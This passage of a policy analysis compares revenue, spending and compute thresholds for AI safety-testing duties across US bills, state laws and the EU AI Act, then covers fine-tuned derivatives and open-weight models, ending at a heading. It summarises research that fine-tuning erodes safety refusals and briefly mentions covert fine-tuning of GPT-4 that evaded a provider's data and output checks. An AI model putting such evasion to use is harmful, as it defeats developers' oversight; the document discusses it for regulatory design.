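The FRONTIER Act would combine revenue with spending on AI. Both figures cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and a company must meet both to enter a tier. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets the following lines:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
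| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework, yearly compliance audit, registration and fees |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, confirms that each tier also carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

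Spread over three years, the lower tier's thresholds come to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. The revenue threshold is about a thirtieth of the states' threshold. Most companies that could spend $333 million a year on AI would probably reach it soon after they began selling anything, so the spending threshold mostly determines which companies fall into this tier.

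The bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. Because evaluation counts, a company could in theory cross the spending threshold by testing more, but the effect is tiny, since a $2.5 million test programme is 0.25 percent of $1 billion. The 36-month period also makes delaying a contract by a few weeks less useful, because the revenue stays in the total for three years. Companies would have to check their position on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing laboratory would reach the next tier sooner than under the state laws. Once the bill's first year had passed, a laboratory that reached that tier would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor.

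The federal bill would penalize small developers more harshly than the states do. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A firm with $10 million in annual revenue could be fined a year's revenue for a single violation that lasted ten days.

The smallest tier's duties still have little substance. All frontier developers would have to include in their model reports any catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. But only large frontier developers must have a framework, so a smaller one may have no such assessments to include.

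Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the $500 million threshold would matter much less.

### What the EU offers small firms

The EU's AI Act sets no revenue threshold for general-purpose AI models, so even a startup with no sales must evaluate its model before putting it on the European market if the model falls into the systemic-risk category. However, the Act's preamble calls for small and medium-sized companies, including startups, to have simplified ways of complying that are not excessively expensive. The Act also directs officials to consider a company's size and capacity when they set reporting commitments in codes of practice.

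These concessions mainly affect paperwork. They do little to reduce spending on elicitation or a biologist's time, which make up much more of the cost of a thorough test than writing the report does.

For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of its turnover. Fines for developers of general-purpose models fall under a separate article without that concession, and the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million, or a year and a half of turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to fine a small company that much, but the company's lawyers still have to consider the possibility.

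Under the EU's general definition, a company is small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Because a company needs to meet only one of these financial limits, a laboratory with 150 staff, little revenue and €1 billion in the bank can qualify, as long as no larger company owns a substantial part of it.

### A rich laboratory with little revenue

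Suppose a laboratory has raised $2 billion from investors, employs 150 people and has trained one model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years. Its revenue in those years was $5 million, $10 million and $25 million, or $40 million in total. The next year it spends at a similar rate and its revenue is $45 million, which raises its total for the latest three years to $80 million.

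By comparison, a retailer might earn $5 billion a year and have spent $300 million on AI over three years, some of it on a training run of the same size.

| Company | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory at first | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Full duty to test, with help for small companies |
| Laboratory a year later | Lighter duties | Large frontier developer | Full duty to test, with help for small companies |
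| Retailer | Large frontier developer | Lighter duties | Full duty to test |

The state laws and the federal bill treat the two companies in opposite ways. The states would place heavier duties on the retailer, which has trained one model as a side project, while the laboratory could stay below their threshold for years. The federal bill would apply to the laboratory, but only once it sold enough. A laboratory that kept its model for research, or relied entirely on investors' money, could spend any amount without entering the federal bill's higher tiers.

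This laboratory could easily afford to test. A $2.5 million programme would be 10 percent of its $25 million revenue but only about 0.2 percent of its three-year AI spending. Judged by revenue, it looks like a company that a testing duty might destroy. A threshold based only on AI spending would classify it correctly from the start.

A laboratory's exemption can also depend on who owns it. New York's text defines an affiliate by control, so a large technology company's revenue would count toward the laboratory's total if it controlled the laboratory, but not if it held only a minority stake. The federal bill's definition, read literally, covers only control through an intermediary, which would leave out a parent company that owns its laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could exempt a laboratory whose parent has all the revenue.

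### The argument over revenue

Startup investors have pressed for exemptions based on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, on behalf of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in exempting them. They argue that a company with enough revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, while a startup would have to divert money from developing its product, so heavy regulatory requirements on startups would leave the market to a few large companies.

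Much of their argument is against alternative thresholds. A threshold based on training cost is hard to apply when several companies contribute to a model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million to train, it is unclear whether the first has spent $10 million or $50 million. They also calculate that the last step in making one small DeepSeek model probably cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it, including Meta's work on the model that DeepSeek started from, cost closer to $1 billion, and a regulator could defend almost any figure between the two. They also reject thresholds based on computing power, because computers get faster and a threshold that looks high today soon covers ordinary companies.

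Revenue avoids these problems, since every company already counts it. But Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low revenue threshold could catch startups that are still spending heavily to bring a product to market, and that even substantial revenue can be a misleading guide to what such a company can afford. The proposed thresholds they describe range from $5 million in Colorado to $100 billion in Texas.

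Their argument is about who can pay for testing, and it does little to identify whose model is dangerous. The rich laboratory shows that revenue can be a poor measure even of who can pay. The federal bill's spending test avoids the problem they raise about shared costs, because it counts what a company itself has spent, including on experiments and failed runs, without dividing up the cost of any particular model. They would probably still object that startups must spend heavily to compete, but a startup that has spent $1 billion in three years can afford a $2.5 million test.

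One of their own estimates supports the bill's figure. They estimate that as much as 90 percent of a model's development cost comes before the final training run. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $112 million in chip rental, the whole project could cost about $1.1 billion, slightly above the bill's $1 billion line. A laboratory that developed most of its own methods would probably meet the spending test, while one that borrowed most of them might fall well short.

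In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues considered general thresholds based on a developer's size undesirable in today's industry. A company of any size can build either a powerful model or a modest one. SB 53, which set out to implement that report, nevertheless includes a threshold based on company size.

*More on SB 53* argues that economists generally dislike size thresholds because they impose different costs on companies doing the same thing. A model trained with 10^26 operations, it says, "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". The post considers the law's costs greater than its benefits for companies of every size, so it favours removing the duties over applying them equally. But whatever one thinks of the law, if the danger comes from the model, a revenue exemption needs some justification other than safety.

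One practical reason for exempting smaller companies, acknowledged in the post, is that compliance is expensive, and an exemption may keep the law from protecting the largest companies against new competitors. Evidence from older regulations can help show how serious that danger is and what drawbacks exemptions have.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley audit exemption

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the act requires a listed company to report on its internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and accounting errors, and to have an outside auditor check them. Regulators let companies delay complying if their shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million, and extended the delay several times. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these smaller companies from the auditor's check.

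The delay created a natural experiment, because companies just above and just below the line were similar but only those above it had to comply. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this line and a similar one of $700 million for foreign companies to separate the law's effects from other changes at the time. Compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. This supports the worry about fixed costs.

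Later work found that the exemption was expensive too. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some of these companies wrongly reported that their internal controls were effective and left the problems unfixed, which cost them an estimated $719 million in operating performance, almost twice the savings. Their failure to disclose bad controls also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. Simply adding this figure to the $719 million would be wrong, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves losses from one group of investors to another.

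In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that its direct costs were substantial and disproportionately high for smaller companies, but later declined. They could not tell whether the Act's total benefits exceeded its total costs, because its indirect effects are much harder to measure than audit fees.

Costs fell partly because the rules improved. In 2007 the audit regulator allowed auditors to focus on the most important risks, adjust their work to the size of the company and rely more on others' work. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, most respondents said the changes had lowered their costs by 25 percent or more a year. Rule changes like these can help companies of every size, while an exemption helps only companies below its size limit.

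These findings apply best to Illinois's yearly audit, which also checks whether a company follows its own procedures. They apply less well to tests of what a model can do. Auditors of internal controls do similar work across thousands of companies, while AI evaluators need new tasks as models improve, so the cost of evaluations may not fall in the same way.

A size exemption makes sense only if the possible harm shrinks along with the company. This is true of investor losses, because outside investors in a company with a $75 million float cannot lose more than $75 million on its shares. Even so, Ge and colleagues' estimates suggest that the exemption cost more than it saved. The harm a small AI developer's model could do has no similar ceiling, and most of it would fall on people who never invested in the company.

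Congress also gave most newly listed companies up to five years before the auditor's check applied. A grace period would suit AI less well because it would cover a laboratory's first models, which might already be capable of serious harm, and might end only after the laboratory had replaced them.

### Privacy law and market concentration

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a regulation can help large firms through their customers. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Their software repeatedly visited each site, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside companies the site used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors.

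One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these companies had fallen by 15 percent. The sites were more likely to keep the largest ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Advertising changed most, with websites cutting their use of suppliers by 24 percent and concentration rising by 25.3 percent.

By the end of the year, overall use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The study gives more weight to the first-week results, because website use of these suppliers had been growing for years and no clean comparison group existed for the later months. Weak enforcement may also have let websites return to their old habits, since European regulators fined no one in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020. The study measured market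 shares and could not observe prices.

For AI, the likely mechanism matters more than the percentages. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large suppliers because these offered better products or lower legal risk. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published framework and an outside audit to an exempt startup with neither. If so, an exemption would save the startup money but make its product harder to sell, and an affordable test from a respected evaluator might help it more.

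The percentages don't apply well to AI. Websites could drop a small supplier in minutes and had many others to choose from, while a company that has built its products around one AI model may find it harder to switch. The frontier market was also concentrated before any of these laws, because training a model costs so much. When a training run costs $112 million, a $231,000 test is unlikely to keep new companies out. Testing is more likely to lead to concentration among companies that fine-tune or train small models, because it could cost them more than training does.

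### Toys made in small batches

American toy regulation has an exemption that is more closely tied to the size of the possible harm. After recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress passed a law in 2008 requiring makers of children's products to have their products tested by independent laboratories. Craftspeople who sold a few hundred wooden toys a year complained that they could not afford the tests, and in 2011 Congress eased the requirements for small-batch manufacturers.

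A maker qualifies if it earned no more than $1 million from consumer products in the previous year, a limit that regulators adjust for inflation. The exemption covers only products of which it made no more than 7,500 units. The maker must register every year, and it must still meet the underlying safety standards and certify that its products comply. It can skip independent laboratory testing for some requirements, such as general rules on toy design, but not for those that address the most serious hazards, including the rules on lead paint, cribs, pacifiers and small parts that a child could choke on.

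This exemption fits the cost-benefit rule because it limits the number of units. A dangerous toy can hurt only the children who have one, so a maker of 7,500 toys can do limited damage. A limit on sales would not have the same effect for AI models, because a copy costs almost nothing and a single user might do enormous damage with it. The toy rules are also better evidence of how to write an exemption than of how well one works, since lower testing costs alone do not show whether children stayed safe.

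Lawmakers could still borrow the exception for grave hazards. A law could excuse small AI developers from tests for everyday harms, such as bias or poor advice, but require tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This would follow the exemption rule much better than a cutoff based on revenue alone.

A toy maker can have a sample tested for lead quite cheaply, but the tests for the gravest AI hazards include the most expensive ones. A laboratory trial of biological risk costs $1.9 million, so a small developer that still had to run one would save little from being exempt from the other tests. Small developers could afford to test for these hazards only if regulators accepted a cheaper test or others helped pay for the expensive one.

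## Developers who fine-tune other people's models

A company that fine-tunes an existing model usually falls outside both the compute and the revenue thresholds, because another developer has done nearly all of the training. Lawmakers therefore need a separate rule for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The EU has a numerical rule, while California's law leaves the question partly open.

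### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, normally the developer that puts it on the market. The Act acknowledges that people may modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission decided that this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It then offered a compute figure as an indication of when a change is that large. A downstream modifier can apply it in four steps:

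1. Estimate the training compute of the original model.
2. Estimate the compute used for the modification.
3. Compare the two. A modifier that used more than a third of the original compute becomes the provider of the modified model.
4. If the original figure is unknown and impossible to estimate, use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

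Suppose a company fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples on one billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 books. The 6ND formula gives:

> Modification: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20
>
> Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24
>
> One third of the original: 2.1 × 10^24

The one-billion-token job is 5,000 times too small to count. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the rule in effect compares amounts of training data, and the company would need more than five trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, chip rental costs about $470 for this job and would cost about $2.4 million for one large enough to count.

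If the company could not estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or about 79 billion tokens. The fallback figures are about the lowest the threshold can normally be, because most general-purpose models were trained with more than 10^23 operations and most systemic-risk models with more than 10^25. A company planning a large modification therefore has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original.

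The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, people who modify large models would reach it sooner than people who make the same change to small ones.

### The duties of a new provider

A developer whose changes cross the threshold needs to document only those changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must generally also appoint a representative in the EU.

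If the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier takes on the full, much heavier duties for such models, including safety evaluations. A modifier at the fallback line of 3.3 × 10^24 operations would have spent about $3.7 million on chips. A thorough test costing $231,000 would add about 6 percent to that, and less for a larger modification. The rule therefore requires testing only from modifiers that can probably afford it.

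The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly a preparation for larger ones. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". An April 2025 draft would have covered more modifiers. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model would meet that threshold at about seven billion tokens, so the company's job would still have been too small.

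The one-third figure appears unchanged in late 2026. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to DLA Piper (2026). Newer answers from the EU's AI Office also discuss fine-tuning by another company. As CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes them, the duties may depend on who controls the resulting system as well as on how much it has changed. If the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold after its current review, the fallback figure for systemic-risk models would also rise.

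The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), argue that a company might become a provider just by putting its own brand on someone else's model. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company takes on the duties if it names the model "PromptCompany-GPT" but can avoid them with an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". If a court agreed, a small company's duties could depend more on its product name than on its compute.

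### Whose compute counts in California

California's SB 53 sets no separate compute threshold for developers who modify existing models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is cumulative, and the statute refers to changes that "the developer" applies to a preceding model. This is simple to apply when one company does all the training. A laboratory that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so it has a frontier model.

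When a second company makes the changes, the law does not clearly say whether it inherits the first company's compute.

| Original training | Another company's modification | If the modifier inherits the original compute | If only its own compute counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | The modifier has a frontier model | Neither company has a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^20 | Both companies have frontier models | Only the original developer has one |

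If the original model's training compute counts toward the fine-tuner's total, someone who spends $470 on fine-tuning could become a frontier developer, who would have to publish a model report and report safety incidents. California's legislators probably did not intend this, because they wanted to spare small companies. But if only the fine-tuner's own compute counts, two independent companies could produce a model above the threshold without either becoming a frontier developer.

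The duty to publish a new report on a substantially modified frontier model raises a similar problem. While the bill was pending, *More on SB 53* asked who would have to report when someone unconnected to the developer modified the model. Large frontier developers must define in their frameworks when a model has changed enough to need a new report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Smaller developers who modify a model do not have to write a framework, so they have no such definition to follow.

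Under the Illinois amendment, the original developer is not responsible for an unaffiliated company's version, but whether that company is itself a frontier developer again depends on whose compute counts. California's vetoed 2024 bill was clearer because it set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for anyone fine-tuning a covered model, according to the California Assembly analysis. That much fine-tuning would cost about $34 million in chip rental, so the bill would have excluded almost every company that works on other people's models.

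### What a small change can do

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or by weakening its refusals, and neither effect depends closely on the compute used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses a 2023 study of techniques that improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore improve a model substantially while using far less than one third of the original training compute, although gains on a particular benchmark may not carry over to a dangerous skill.

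The evidence on refusals is more worrying because developers can weaken them by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments that compared models before and after further training. Some researchers deliberately used harmful data and cheaply undid the safety training of Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Others used ordinary data, and in one of their experiments the 7-billion-parameter model became less safe after training on grade-school mathematics problems.

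A possible explanation is that safety training changes too little of the model. Research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters. Further training for another purpose could easily disturb such a limited change. The paper also points out that filters for toxic text can remove openly harmful training examples but are much less likely to catch harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. A company could therefore check its data carefully and still produce a less safe model.

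A developer might also not notice that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. *SPQR* (2025) is a benchmark for image-generating models that measures safety, how well a picture follows the prompt, picture quality, and whether the model stays safe after later training. Its experiments covered several base models, types of fine-tuning and subject areas. In many cases, benign fine-tuning maintained or improved picture quality but brought back harmful output, so a developer that checked only quality would have concluded that the fine-tuning had worked.

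Harmless training can also repair some damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. After training on a narrow set of data, the model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After more training on harmless examples, its answer to the same prompt was judgmental and stereotyped but scored only 55. One pair of answers cannot establish the size of the effect, but it illustrates why developers can't tell whether fine-tuning will make a model more or less safe just from knowing that their data is harmless.

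These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but poor evidence of how often it creates a serious danger. A model that stops refusing questions about viruses is a threat only if it can answer them well, which a small model from 2023 probably can't. The same loss of refusals would matter far more in a model as capable as the best of 2026. None of the experiments measured what share of ordinary fine-tuned models would fail a test for catastrophic risks.

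### The gap in responsibility

Under the EU's rule, the duty to test depends on the original model's status and on the size of the change.

| Original model | Modification | Duty to test the original | Duty to test the modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | A third or less | None | None |
| No systemic risk | More than a third | None | Modifier, but only if the new model carries systemic risk |
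| Systemic risk | A third or less | Original developer | Modifier has none |
| Systemic risk | More than a third | Original developer | Modifier |

The drug-industry company that trains a model on chemistry papers would normally be in the first or third row. If it started from the 70-billion-parameter model, neither it nor the original developer would have to run a safety test, because the original model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If it started from a systemic-risk model, the original developer would have tested the model without the chemistry training. That developer's duties continue throughout the model's life, but it may not know that the chemistry version exists.

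The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments. A developer can foresee that some customers will weaken a model's refusals, and can test for that in general, but it is much less likely to foresee the effect of one company's private chemistry data.

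Hacker and Holweg give a starker example, in which an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from an internet forum. If only original developers have the model duties, nobody has to evaluate the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and a chatbot is not a "high-risk" product under the Act. They argue that courts should avoid this outcome by treating some modifiers as providers. Under the Commission's compute figure, however, the organisation would not count as a provider if it used a third or less of the compute used to train the original model.

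Several smaller changes can also add up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total of their modifications in case these exceed one third of the original compute. But the guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding up the work of different companies. If four unconnected companies modify a model in turn, each using 20 percent of the original compute, they use 80 percent in total, but each company stays below one third.

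Under the draft guidelines, according to Hacker and Holweg, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 operations for the first time. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this rule. A company could now add 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, and still be below the one-third threshold.

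The gap is narrower for closed models. Many developers let customers upload data and fine-tune a model on the developer's servers. The Commission says control over the weights may matter in deciding who modified the model. If the original developer counts as the modifier, the tuned version remains part of the same model, and that developer must keep assessing its risks.

### How many derivative models exist

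Nobody has an exact count of modified models. Williams and colleagues cite an early 2025 figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face and say that many seem to be modified versions of earlier ones. If between a quarter and three quarters were modified, that platform alone would have hosted roughly 225,000 to 675,000 of them.

This range is only a rough guide to the testing problem. Many of the 900,000 models are far too weak to help anyone cause a disaster, and a single developer may upload dozens of versions. But the figure leaves out models that companies keep private. It is also nearly two years old, and the number of developers who modify models can grow quickly. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, which allows fine-tuning, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

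If there are 450,000 derivatives, the middle of the range, a minimal test of each would cost about $4.8 billion at $10,600 per test. The tests would also take engineers and biologists 43 million hours, equal to a year of full-time work for about 21,600 people. There are not nearly enough qualified biologists to do this work.

### Why not test them all?

Most derivative models are probably harmless, and requiring tests for all of them would end much of the hobby and academic work on them. The minimal test costs more than 20 times as much as the $470 fine-tuning job, and the thorough one almost 500 times as much. A student who trained a model to write like a favourite poet would stop, or stop publishing. Some of the lost work would be safety research, since academics often fine-tune models to find out how safeguards fail.

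Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be partly because injuries are hard to trace to a modification and reporters rarely check whether anyone had altered the model. They still expect such harms to increase as more people modify models. The small number of proven cases is a good reason not to burden everyone who modifies a model, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters, because the risk could exist before any had happened.

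A testing duty would also do little about people who remove safeguards on purpose, because they would ignore it. It is more useful for well-meaning companies that would fix a problem if they knew about it. Under the cost-benefit rule, a $10,600 test is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 1 in 94,000. A reduction that large seems plausible for a chemistry version of one of the best models, and very implausible for the poetry model.

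Lawmakers could therefore limit the duty based on the strength of the original model, the subject of the new data and whether the modifier distributes the result. If 1 percent of the 450,000 derivatives met such criteria, minimal tests would cost about $48 million. The 1 percent is only an assumption, but it shows how much the cost depends on which models the duty covers. If the share is that small, testing every derivative would mean spending nearly all the money on models that don't meet the criteria.

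### Duties on the product

The EU's high-risk rules cover products that use AI for purposes such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, whoever trained the underlying model. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Under draft guidance from the Commission, a company that presents its system as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses would be treated as offering it for those uses too.

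Product rules suit errors that arise from a particular use. Hacker and Holweg describe a system that gives factory workers maintenance advice from outdated manuals. Testing the finished product could reveal this problem, which a general test of the model might miss. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law, and might therefore have to pay for injuries caused by defects.

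The rules work less well for catastrophic misuse, because they depend mainly on the purpose a company intends. The drug company intends its model to help chemists, and a customer who asks it about nerve agents is not using it as intended. The threat of damages would not help much either if the company has few assets. A developer that modifies a model and releases only the weights may have no finished product to regulate.

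### Duties on the original developer

Hacker and Holweg favour putting many duties on the original developer, because it is cheaper for one company to act at the source than for a thousand to act later. The original developer usually has more money, knows the model better and may already have a set of tests. Williams and colleagues also expect rules for original developers to be necessary, which could require stronger safeguards or limits on the changes customers may make.

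This remedy is most practical when fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can test the changed model before the customer uses it and could charge the customer for the test. The developer would need to test the finished model because checking only the uploaded data is not enough. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface, evading checks on both the training data and the model's answers.

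The original developer of an open-weight model can fine-tune its own copy before release to see what others might do, but it cannot monitor every later version. If it were strictly liable for other people's changes, it might also forbid harmless modifications or stop publishing weights. Regulators would then be protecting the public partly by ending the kind of work that the exemption for small modifiers was meant to preserve.

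### A short retest

The modifier could instead check whether its own change had made the model more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule and adding a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider however much compute it had used. Training on ordinary machinery data would usually pass the scan, but connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files would not, even though this involves no training.

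Scanning the training data costs little and would probably flag the chemistry papers. But a scan relies on someone predicting which data will cause harm, so it would miss the model that became less safe after training on school mathematics. To find that kind of damage, someone has to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and compare their answers.

Hacker and Holweg recommend that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the company that modifies it test its version in the setting where customers will use it. Keeping a copy of the base model would help investigators determine which company introduced a fault.

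One part of their proposal could exempt the wrong models. They would treat a change as minor if it reduced several kinds of risk and increased only one, provided the reductions were the most relevant to the model's intended purpose. The chemistry model might make fewer factual errors and handle private data better, but answer more questions about weapons. Because the model is meant for drug research, the improvements could be judged more relevant, and the change would then count as minor. Elsewhere they say a substantial increase in even one relevant risk, including biochemical risk, should make a change substantial. That rule is safer for catastrophic harms.

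A retest can be much cheaper than a first test because the questions, software and original results already exist. In the minimal budget, model usage costs $231, about half the price of the fine-tuning job. If the original developer supplied automated tests, a small company could run them for a few hundred dollars and pay a biologist only if the results had changed. These tests would detect weakened refusals more easily than new expertise in chemistry, which the original questions might not cover.

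## Open-weight models

Outsiders can easily test open-weight models, but usually only after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading. Developers may also earn little from models they give away, which leaves them less money for their own tests.

### Who can test and who pays

In July 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Unlike the developer of a closed model, Z.ai could not cap CAISI's usage or end its access early.

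The testers had extra work to do because they ran Z.ai's model themselves. They had to choose between versions of the weights, and they repeated two of Z.ai's benchmark tests to check that they had set the model up properly. Scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, so an outsider who misses such a detail can underestimate a model's abilities.

Open-weight models can be very cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But paying people to interpret the results costs the same as for any other model.

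Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing from even their largest users. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese open-weight models and told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, consider it uncertain whether Chinese laboratories' ways of making money from open models will last. Still, Z.ai can afford to test. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, and a thorough test with a recurring cost of $231,000 would have taken 0.2 percent of that. A university group that publishes weights may have no revenue to pay for such a test.

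The timing of a test matters far more for an open model than for a closed one. Suppose a fault would cause harm evenly over the year after release, and testers find it after one month. The developer of a closed model can fix the fault or withdraw the model, preventing up to eleven twelfths of the harm. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Testers can still warn honest users and tell defenders what to prepare for, but a late test does little to stop deliberate misuse.

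### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from paperwork. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption depends on the licence, on payment and on what the developer publishes.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to negotiate a separate licence. The developer may ask for credit, verify users' identities for security, and prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the limits are proportionate and objective.

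The developer also may not make money from access to the model, a condition the Commission interprets broadly. A developer fails it by offering the model only on its own website and showing advertisements there, or by letting academics use the model free but charging businesses. The developer may still sell optional support, or a premium version alongside the free one. Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, including its capabilities and limitations.

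A developer that meets these conditions does not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about either. The waived documentation includes evaluation results, so a developer that tests an exempt model does not have to write them up for the regulator.

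The Act's exemption for open models ends when a model falls into the systemic-risk category. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and instructions already makes a model fairly transparent. Neither reason has much to do with whether a model is dangerous, since published weights don't show what a model can do until someone runs it. The exemption never excuses anyone from a safety test, because the Act requires no such test of general-purpose models below systemic risk and gives open developers the same duty as everyone else above it.

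Some developers may lose the exemption because their licences restrict commercial use. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) describes new licences for Chinese models that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with such a licence would not qualify for the exemption.

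### California's equal treatment

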